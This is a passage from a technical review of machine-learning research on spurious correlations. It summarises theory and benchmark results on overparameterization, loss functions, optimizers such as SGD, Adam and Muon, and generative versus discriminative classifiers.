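where α is the majority's share of the data and βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. This looks like exactly the kind of rule a developer could apply in advance. But Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition and treat both values as unknown, so there is nothing to measure before training. The result also covers only an initial period of unspecified length.

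### Larger models and memorized exceptions

Memorizing exceptions requires spare capacity, and modern networks have plenty. A model is overparameterized if it is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured how model size affects worst-group error, using a reweighted loss in which every group counts equally. They trained models to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, but networks large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model with zero training error did better than 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both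 datasets.

Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so a smaller model helps only when combined with reweighting. The composition of the data also matters, since larger models did better on the worst group in simulations with equal numbers of majority and minority examples.

The theory behind these results compares how much each classifier must memorize, as in the example with 100 points. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the minority, so its squared norm grows with the size of the minority. If the core feature is noisy, a classifier that uses it has to memorize a fixed fraction of all the examples, so its squared norm grows with the whole data set. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a sufficiently overparameterized linear model then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter for a model without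 extra features to use for memorization. The proof assumes an extreme imbalance, in which the minority contains at least 100 examples but makes up at most one example in 2,001. This implies a training set of more than 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, the minority is one image in 20. The theorem supports the mechanism, but only the experiments provide evidence that the mechanism operates at realistic proportions.

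Reweighting does not change the max-margin solution, because each example imposes the same constraint whatever its weight in the loss. Discarding majority examples can change the solution by removing constraints. In the example with 100 points, keeping only 10 of the 90 majority points gives a squared norm of 20 + 21s², which is lowest at s = 0. Sagawa and colleagues tested this mechanism directly by discarding examples from CelebA until all four groups were equal in size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was about as low as that of the best small model.

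The failure can also occur without overparameterization. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 examples. One feature equalled the label and was sufficient on its own. Another was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model classified all the training data correctly, using the noise to fit the examples where the large feature disagreed with the label. Even after 50,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

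Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier behaves this way if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough. The theorem does not give values for these thresholds, only a proof that they exist. When the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, it also requires the share of exceptions to shrink slowly as the data set grows. It therefore does not show that a fixed 10% of exceptions causes the failure in arbitrarily large data sets.

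### Gradient starvation and losses that control the margin

Under logistic loss, once a model classifies an example confidently by its background, that example has almost no further influence on training, so little remains to make the model learn the bird. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) names this effect and defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the examples partly share them. The proof covers two classes, a small amount of overlap, and networks wide enough to be nearly linear in their parameters. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adds that memorization makes the problem worse, because it can bring the training loss to zero before the model has learned the robust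 pattern.

A recent proof goes beyond nearly linear networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a two-layer network through ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, and a third input is spuriously correlated with it. The network learns the third input first and exponentially fast, after which the large margins on the majority suppress the learning of the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, with an amount of data that would be enough to learn the rule if the spurious input were absent. (Part of the reason is simplicity bias, since the spurious pattern is also simpler in form than the core one.)

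This result again requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero. When the share is constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while also keeping the spurious feature, so starvation may delay that learning for a long time without preventing it.

If the failure comes from the shape of the loss, a different loss should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

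log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2)m².

Unlike plain logistic loss, this loss has a minimum at a finite margin (about 1.2 for λ = 0.2), so a very confident prediction based on the background raises it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by 3 points.

Puli and colleagues explain the benefit differently. An assumption behind the starvation theory fails in their own simple linear task, yet the penalty still works there. They think it works because it pushes all margins towards the same value. A classifier that uses the background has large margins on the majority and small ones on the exceptions, whereas a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. They prove that in their linear task, with more examples than features, a classifier with exactly equal margins must rely on the core feature alone. They then tested spectral decoupling and three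 other losses that discourage large margins. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for standard training and two of these losses, averaged over two runs. The first figure in each cell is for models tuned with group labels in the validation data, and the second for models tuned without them. CivilComments is a data set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are spuriously correlated with toxicity.

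| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (ERM) | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty on outputs | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |

All four losses beat ERM on every data set in both settings. The second setting matters most for choosing an algorithm in advance, because a developer who has not identified the spurious feature has no group labels to tune with. But the gains are smaller than the first CelebA result suggested. Spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 43 points in the original experiment and by 9 in this one, mainly because Puli and colleagues also tuned the ERM baseline's learning rate and weight penalty. Tuning these two hyperparameters alone changed ERM's CelebA result by more than 20 points. They suggest that large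 values of both keep margins from growing, much as the new losses do.

Puli and colleagues' theorem does not explain the gains in the table either, since it requires more examples than features and the networks were overparameterized. In the example with 100 points and no shared core feature, the max-margin solution already gives every point a margin of 1, so equalizing the margins would not change the solution. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that with overparameterization many equal-margin solutions exist and something else must determine which one is learned.

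### What a developer can predict

The first premise holds for linear classifiers trained to a low logistic loss, in that a developer can say before training which conditions will tend to make the classifier use a spurious feature. It will tend to use one that has high variance and few exceptions, especially if the core features are hard to use and the model can memorize the exceptions. Simulations, proofs and experiments on real data support this. The developer cannot yet predict how heavily the classifier will depend on the feature, because the theorems have loose bounds or unspecified constants, or assume minority groups far smaller than those in the benchmarks.

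The prediction also has to specify the regularization. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend penalizing large weights to counter statistical skew, because the penalty speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. But under geometric skew, the max-margin solution itself uses the spurious feature, and Holstege and colleagues show that the penalty favours high-variance directions. Ordinary tuning, which picks the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss, doesn't resolve this conflict. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that, in linear regression, this penalty lies in a range where strengthening it increases the spurious correlation that the model learns.

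For deep networks, the premise is supported more by experiments than by proofs. Reliance on spurious features appears repeatedly under the conditions that the linear theory identifies, and changing the loss as the theory suggests reduces it on three benchmarks. But changing the learning rate and weight penalty can shift results by 20 points, which is more than most of the differences between losses, so a prediction has to specify these two settings as well as the stopping rule.

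## How the optimizer changes which features are learned

For linear classifiers, gradient descent on separable data leads to the max-margin solution. In neural networks, the solution training reaches depends partly on the optimizer.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest widely used optimizer, computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step and moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, long the default in deep learning, divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes a similar correction to the update for each weight matrix as a whole. Developers adopted Adam and Muon mainly because they speed up training, but both can change which features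 a network relies on.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple models. Researchers had already proposed it as a reason large networks generalize well, but had not settled what "simple" meant. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gave a definition that experiments could test, and showed that the same tendency can cause failures. Under this definition, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If positive values always mean one class and negative values the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, the boundary needs four pieces.

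Shah and colleagues built a data set with 50 features, each of which determined the label by itself. One feature was simple, with a single threshold separating the classes, and the other 49 were complex, with the classes alternating across five bands. After training networks with SGD, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke the link between those features and the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features left it unchanged. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the training data.

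The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on photographs alone. The bias persisted even when it lowered ordinary test accuracy. In another data set, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while the complex features could predict all of them. Even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings, the networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% on the test set.

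A classifier that combined all the features would have had a much wider margin, so these networks were not maximizing the margin in the input space. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features tend to be simple, which would explain why networks prefer them, but their experiments do not test this hypothesis about real data. Testing it is hard because it requires separating an image into features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general and rigorous definition, which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data.

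### Learning features in turn or together

The mathematics is clearest for a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x, which is linear in the input x. Training is still nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

The matrix of correlations between inputs and labels splits into separate directions, each with a strength s (its singular value). A direction is stronger if the feature behind it is larger, more frequent or more closely tied to the label. Let a be the amount of one direction that the network has learned so far, which should eventually reach s. If the weights start out very small and the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, gradient descent gives

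da/dt = 2a(s − a).

At first a is nearly zero, and it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, slowing only as it approaches s. The time needed to learn a direction is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong directions first. If two directions have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from a = 0.001, then at t = 1.5 the network has learned 98% of the strong direction and 2% of the weak one, and for a while it is practically a model with a single feature.

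Muon removes this head start. Its update has three steps:

1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of past gradients, Gₜ = μGₜ₋₁ + ∇L(Wₜ).
2. Split the result into directions and their strengths, Gₜ = PSQᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S contains the strengths.
3. Set every non-zero strength to 1 and take a step of size η, Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηPQᵀ.

If a gradient has strengths 4 and 1, SGD moves the weights four times as far in the first direction as in the second, and Muon moves them equally far in both. (Splitting a large matrix exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation.)

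Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out what this does to a deep linear network, using a simplified Muon with an exact split and no memory of past gradients. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a version that compares directly with the equation above. Each layer now grows at the same constant rate in every direction, so the product of the two layers is

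a(t) = min(t², s).

The time needed to learn a direction is proportional to √s. In the example, both directions reach a = 1 at t = 1, which is all of the weak direction but only a quarter of the strong one. The strong direction is complete at t = 2. Adam's update is harder to analyse, but Dragutinović and colleagues note that a common simplification of Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient, follows exactly the same path as simplified Muon when the weight matrices are diagonal.

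This theory has two limitations. In its linear model, both methods end at the same solution, so the optimizer matters only if training stops early. The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs, but a core feature and a spurious feature that both predict the label well must be correlated with each other.

### The coloured patch and the planted pixel

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee et al., 2025) compares SGD and Adam on handwritten digits from MNIST. The researchers put a small coloured patch in the corner of each image, red for the digit 0 and green for the digits 1 and 2, and trained a two-layer network to tell the 0s from the rest. They swapped the colours in the test images. The SGD network classified 66.6% of these images correctly, and the Adam network classified 86% correctly. A network that used only the patch would have scored zero, so both had learned something about the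 digits. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that the SGD network had learned a simpler rule.

Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. But a network trained with Adam can still do worse than guessing on the worst group. On images that joined digits to photographs, with the digit matching the label 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, compared with 50% for guessing. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so the Adam network had learned more about the photographs than its original predictions showed.

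Dragutinović and colleagues got a less favourable result for the newer optimizers. They added one pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the pixel or the handwriting was enough to identify the digit. They trained a small convolutional network, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD relied on it less than the one trained with Muon, but the order reversed as the pixel got brighter. Adam, too, could do worse than SGD. The reversal also occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

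At the standard brightness, the difference lasted to the end of training. When the pixel and the handwriting disagreed, the SGD network more often classified by the handwriting and the Muon network by the pixel. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover either feature in both networks, so both had learned both features, and the optimizer had changed how much weight each feature got in the final prediction. The comparison across brightness levels is less useful for a developer because it uses each network's peak accuracy on the shifted images, and finding that peak requires testing on shifted images during training.

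The patch and pixel results are compatible if the outcome depends on which feature is stronger. SGD favours the strongest feature in the data, which helps when that feature is the core one, as the handwriting is when the pixel is faint, and does harm when it is the spurious one. Muon and Adam give the weaker feature a larger role than SGD does, whether it is core or spurious. In the numerical example above, the feature with strength 4 could be the bird or the background, and the equations would be the same.

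Another experiment on coloured digits supports this explanation. In the Muon study, Vasudeva and colleagues gave each digit its usual colour in 99% of the training images. They found that the strongest directions in these images encoded colour, while weaker ones encoded the digit's shape. As the theory predicts, Muon did better than the other optimizers tested on digits with the unusual colour, mostly early in training. Nobody measured the strengths in the patch experiment, but the patch was probably a strong feature because it came in only two versions, and each appeared in every image of its class. The planted pixel, by contrast, had ten possible positions, each used in about a tenth of the images.

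A feature's strength is different from its simplicity as Shah and colleagues define it. A threshold detects a planted pixel equally well at any brightness, so their measure would rank a faint pixel and a bright one as equally simple and could not predict the reversal. They also found that, on artificial data with five-band and seven-band features, networks trained with Adam or a related optimizer, RMSProp, ignored the complex features as completely as networks trained with SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that a network trained with a simplified Adam uses a complex feature that one trained with gradient descent ignores, but their feature has only three clusters of values, and the proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss. Adam's advantage may not extend to much more complex features.

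### When learning in turn helps

SGD's bias toward strong directions can also help a network learn a rule shared by several parts of a task. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a "routing" task, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven output channels each had to produce the same four target vectors. All inputs passed through one shared layer. The training data contained only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel.

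Networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for unseen combinations. The Muon network had memorized each training combination separately. In this task, the pathway for the common rule serves many combinations and receives a gradient from each, so under SGD it grows faster than pathways that serve only one. Muon's update gives strong and weak directions equal strength, which removes this advantage.

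Full Muon had the same difficulty in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network learned to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, with steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 in the training data. It handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon or Adam.

### Learning rates

The size of the steps can matter as much as the choice of optimizer. *Large Learning Rates* compared networks trained with different learning rates (the factor η in the update). The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across those rates, in percent. For CelebA this is worst-group accuracy, and for the other data sets it is accuracy on test images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

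| Data set | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Two digits, the brighter one spurious | ResNet50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| Digit joined to photograph | ResNet18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Digit joined to photograph | Fully connected | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9 | 48.2 |

Higher learning rates generally gave better results until they made training unstable. The effect was much larger in deep image networks than in fully connected ones, and it occurred with both Adam and SGD.

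*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* attributes the robustness to the effect of confident mistakes on training. Early in training, a network tends to rely on the spurious feature, so it is right on most examples and wrong on the exceptions. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, which increases its confidence. Suppose a batch has 95 ordinary examples and 5 exceptions. If the margins are 1 on the ordinary examples and −1 on the exceptions, the exceptions contribute 18% of the logistic loss. If the margins are 5 and −5, they contribute 97.5%. Training then behaves as if the exceptions had a much larger weight, and the resulting updates disrupt the parts of the network that depend on the spurious feature. With small steps, the network can keep those parts and memorize the exceptions.

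The networks in which exceptions most dominated the loss at some point in training were also the most accurate on the test images, which supports this mechanism but is only a correlation. Puli and colleagues had instead suggested that large learning rates bring a network closer to equal margins on all examples, and had found that the average losses on ordinary examples and exceptions were closer together at large rates. On Colored MNIST and the two-digit images, however, they were closer together at small rates. The mechanism of confident mistakes also needs exceptions in the training data, so it doesn't help when the spurious feature matches the label in every training image, as the coloured patch did.

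A difference between two optimizers may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each one. On Colored MNIST, changing the learning rate alone moved ResNet18's result by 23 points, more than the 19 points between SGD and Adam in the patch experiment. Changing the batch size or the momentum (the weight on past gradients) had effects of similar size. Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each optimizer separately, so tuning is a less likely explanation for their reversal.

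### What a developer would need to know about the data

A claim that Adam or Muon avoids shortcuts is incomplete unless it also describes the data. The first premise, that a developer can state an algorithm's tendency before training, holds conditionally. SGD tends to favour the strongest feature, while Muon and Adam tend to give weaker features a larger role. As with linear classifiers, a developer can predict the direction of the effect but not its size, and the prediction depends on the training settings.

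This shifts much of the difficulty to the second premise, that a developer can recognize the conditions that trigger the failure. To choose between SGD and Muon on these grounds, the developer has to know whether the spurious feature is stronger than the core one. For coloured digits, a standard analysis of the training images can show this before training. In photographs, a background of water or forest does not correspond to a single direction in the pixels, so the same analysis may not show it. A developer who knew the spurious feature well enough to measure its strength could often deal with it directly in the data. Without such knowledge, Adam's better results on the four common benchmarks are a modest reason to prefer it to SGD on similar tasks, but not on tasks in which the core feature dominates.

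### From small experiments to large models

Most of the evidence on Muon comes from very small networks. Dragutinović and colleagues ran each experiment in minutes on a single graphics card, and they leave open how Muon behaves at larger scale. SGD's advantage in the transformer task disappeared when they switched to the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or added feed-forward layers, all of which language models normally use.

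SGD is not a realistic option for the largest models because nobody yet knows how to keep their training stable with it. Developers of language models mostly choose between Adam and Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model. The theory predicts a smaller difference between those two than between either one and SGD.

Developers also seldom start from random weights when they adapt a large model to a task. Shah and colleagues found that a network that had first learned the complex features kept using them to some extent after a simple feature became available. Pretraining could therefore weaken simplicity bias if it teaches a model the core features. The Swin Transformer in the table was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and changing its learning rate by a factor of 1,000 moved its worst-group accuracy by only 7 points. This result covers one model on one data set, and none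 of these studies compares how Adam and Muon affect a large language model's use of spurious features.

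## Inference mechanisms whose errors can be derived beforehand

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learn p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input, and the developer chooses how to train them. The developer can also choose the procedure that turns a model into an answer. For example, the developer can have the model learn p(y | x) directly, or have it learn what the inputs of each class look like and then apply Bayes' rule. When exact Bayesian calculation takes too much computation, the developer also has to pick an approximation. In both cases, some of the errors follow from the mathematics of the procedure.

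### Learning what each class looks like

A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x). A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an input among inputs of a given class, and picks the label y with the largest value of

p(x | y) p(y).

The simple Bayes model in the pneumonia project was a generative classifier. For Waterbirds, such a classifier estimates how probable a picture is among pictures of waterbirds and among pictures of landbirds. It then weights each probability by how common that type of bird is and compares the results.

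Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative training avoids gradient starvation, in which the learning signal disappears once the background gives confident answers. They attribute this to the loss, −log p(x | y), which depends on the whole input. A model that has learned only that waterbirds appear over water still gives a low probability to the particular beak and feathers in a picture, so it can keep reducing its loss by learning about them.

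A generative model that has learned what the birds look like can still misclassify one, because Bayes' rule combines the evidence from the bird with the evidence from the background. In the Waterbirds training set, a land background alone puts the odds at 62 to 1 against a waterbird. An accurate generative model reproduces those odds, so it classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if the bird's appearance is more than 62 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. A gull should easily meet this condition in a clear photograph but may not in a blurred one.

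### How the two kinds of model compute an answer

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To classify an image x, the procedure mixes it with random noise ε,

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a sets the proportions. The network then predicts the noise from the mixture and a candidate label. If the label is right, the prediction should be slightly better, so the average squared error can replace the likelihood, which is too hard to compute:

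log p(x | y) ≈ −average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε‖²,

apart from constants and weights. The classifier repeats this with many noise samples for every label and picks the label with the smallest error.

For text they used an autoregressive model, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. They put a special token for the class at the start of the text, so that

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y).

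One pass through the network gives this sum for one label, and a task with ten labels needs ten passes.

### Five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared these classifiers with ERM and with three discriminative methods designed to resist spurious features. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, Camelyon and FMoW. Camelyon has tissue images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images, and both the period and the mix of regions differ between training and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon, where it means accuracy at the fourth hospital.

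| Data set | ERM, shifted | Best other discriminative method, shifted | Generative, shifted | ERM, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

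The generative classifier did best under distribution shift on all five data sets, though on CelebA its lead over a method that only balances the classes was half a point. On CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and selected them by class-balanced in-distribution accuracy, without group labels. This keeps the comparison fair and realistic but makes the baselines weak. Pretrained networks had already reached 60% or more on the worst group of Waterbirds with plain ERM, and Puli and colleagues got nearly 79% without group labels by changing the loss. Those figures come from different training runs, so we can't use them to decide which method is better, but they suggest that the 47-point gap on Waterbirds reflects training from scratch more than what a developer would gain in practice. Li and colleagues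 tested a pretrained discriminative network only on CelebA, where pretraining helped but closed little of the gap.

The generative image models also relied partly on pretraining, because they worked on compressed images produced by a pretrained encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with a simple one fitted to each data set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy at the new Camelyon hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. They conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect, but on Waterbirds it accounts for more than a third of the models' advantage over ERM.

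### Testing the explanation

To test whether generative training preserves a learning signal, Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradient from individual CivilComments examples. Their minority group was toxic comments that mention Black people. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient vanished quickly, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two stayed similar and grew slightly. This is the expected result if generative training preserves the signal, but the test is weak because a model can always make a particular text more probable, and the persistent gradient may just be improving its prediction of punctuation.

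A better test changed only the training objective. If generative training helps because the model learns more about language, then learning to predict the text without the label should help too. Li and colleagues moved the class token to the end of the text, so that the same model learned p(x) and p(y | x) together. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for p(y | x) alone and 61.4% for p(x | y). The architecture and number of parameters were the same in all three cases. (The encoder that served as the ERM baseline in the table got 53.3% with the same discriminative objective, so architecture matters a good deal as well.)

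For images, model size was a possible confounder, since the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger ResNets, trained with a range of learning rates and weight penalties, did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. Even the largest, ResNet-152, is several times smaller than the diffusion model, so these tests don't fully rule out an effect of size. On CivilComments, size is an unlikely explanation because the discriminative baseline was the larger model.

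### A Gaussian example in which the ranking reverses

Li and colleagues also studied a task simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve around y with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the rest, and about a thousand further features are pure noise. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative classifier that treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. LDA gives the classes separate means μ₊ and μ₋ but one shared covariance matrix Σ, which leads to the weights

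w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes. The two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA did far better on the minority. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until there were thousands of examples. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in distribution and on the minority.

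The reversal is easiest to see with unlimited data, when the noise features drop out. Each LDA weight is then the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. The core feature's weight is 2/σ². The spurious feature has means of ±0.8B and a within-class variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or 4.4/B. It therefore moves the LDA score by 4.4 whatever the value of B, whereas max-margin classifiers rely more on larger features.

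At σ = 0.15 the core feature contributes 89 on average, so the 4.4 that LDA assigns to the spurious feature hardly matters. At σ = 0.6 the core feature contributes only 5.6, and LDA gets just 63% of the minority right. Logistic regression gets 84% because it learns the spurious feature's correct contribution, ln 9, or about 2.2. LDA doubles that contribution because it treats a feature with two possible values as normally distributed. This mistaken assumption also lowers in-distribution accuracy, which is 96.2% for LDA and 97.5% for logistic regression.

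Logistic regression's poor result at σ = 0.15, by contrast, is a small-sample failure, since a thousand noise features let it memorize the exceptions.

### The phase diagram

By varying the size B of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise, Li and colleagues mapped out which method wins where, using 32 training examples and 1,024 features. They call the result a generalization phase diagram, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure. Their map has three main regions:

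- With a lot of noise, the generative classifier is better both in distribution and under shift, because logistic regression overfits.
- With little noise, logistic regression is better on both.
- With moderate noise and a strong enough spurious feature, logistic regression is better in distribution and the generative classifier is better under shift.

The remaining combination is very rare. As σ rises, the generative classifier uses the spurious and noise features more.

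Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in the high-noise region, CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region, and Camelyon on the border. They did this after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that B and the noise variance are hard to match to properties of real images or text, so a developer can't yet tell beforehand which region a new data set belongs to. In the mixed region, the wrong method also has the higher ordinary held-out accuracy.

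### Criticism and attempts to replicate

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon make the most direct challenge in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026). They object that the Gaussian example compares two estimation procedures as well as two objectives, since LDA has an exact formula and logistic regression requires iterative training. They trained two small neural networks of nearly equal size by the same procedure on a similar task, one to learn p(y | x) and the other p(x | y). The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of data, and the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance as they added noise features. The ranking was the same for a pair of small transformers.

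The collapse under noise probably comes from errors in modeling the noise features. These features have the same distribution in both classes, so in an accurate model their contributions to log p(x | +1) and log p(x | −1) cancel. In an inaccurate model, each feature leaves a small error, and the errors add up. The performance of a generative classifier therefore depends on how well it models the whole input, including the irrelevant features.

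The same reasoning may explain a failure on text. Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English, and matched slang to praise in up to 90% of the training examples. At 90%, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT, a discriminative classifier. An accurate generative model would count an unexpected style only once, because the first few words make the rest of the Shakespearean vocabulary predictable. A model trained on little Shakespearean praise may count the style again at every word, until it outweighs the few words that carry the sentiment.

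They also repeated the CivilComments comparison. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The small, medium and large models started from random weights.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

These results contradict those of Li and colleagues in two ways. The generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one, and putting the label last gave the best results for medium and large models, though it had made no difference in Li and colleagues' results.

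The zero probably doesn't indicate a shortcut, because the small generative model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 score of 0.833 are exactly what a classifier gets by calling every comment harmless. How each team selected its models may explain some of the remaining conflict. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which is dominated by the harmless majority, while Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which favours a model that flags more comments as toxic. Such a model has lower overall accuracy but does better on groups of toxic comments. Li and colleagues' generative classifier fits that description, since its overall accuracy of 79.8% is lower than it would get by calling everything harmless. Nobody has yet run both classifiers under both selection rules.

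Many of the Amazon researchers had already studied ordinary text corruption. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from scratch on nine data sets and replaced a growing share of the tokens with random ones. With 12 layers, the autoregressive classifier lost a tenth of its performance when 28.9% of tokens were random, the discriminative encoder at 32.2% and a text diffusion model at 35.6%. Generative classifiers did better when labelled data were scarce and the model was large. The study did not test distribution shift.

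On images, the benefit may come from diffusion models rather than from generative classification in general. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024), large text-to-image models relied on shape much as people do, but they had been trained on far more data than a typical classifier. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same objects, a diffusion classifier reached 53.7% accuracy, ResNet-50 45.5% and an autoregressive image classifier 34.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the robustness comes from learning to remove noise. But the diffusion classifier did worse than ResNet-50 on two other shifted test sets, one of artistic renditions and one of household objects in unusual positions. Unlike Waterbirds,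 none of these tests isolates a known spurious feature.

### The cost of each answer

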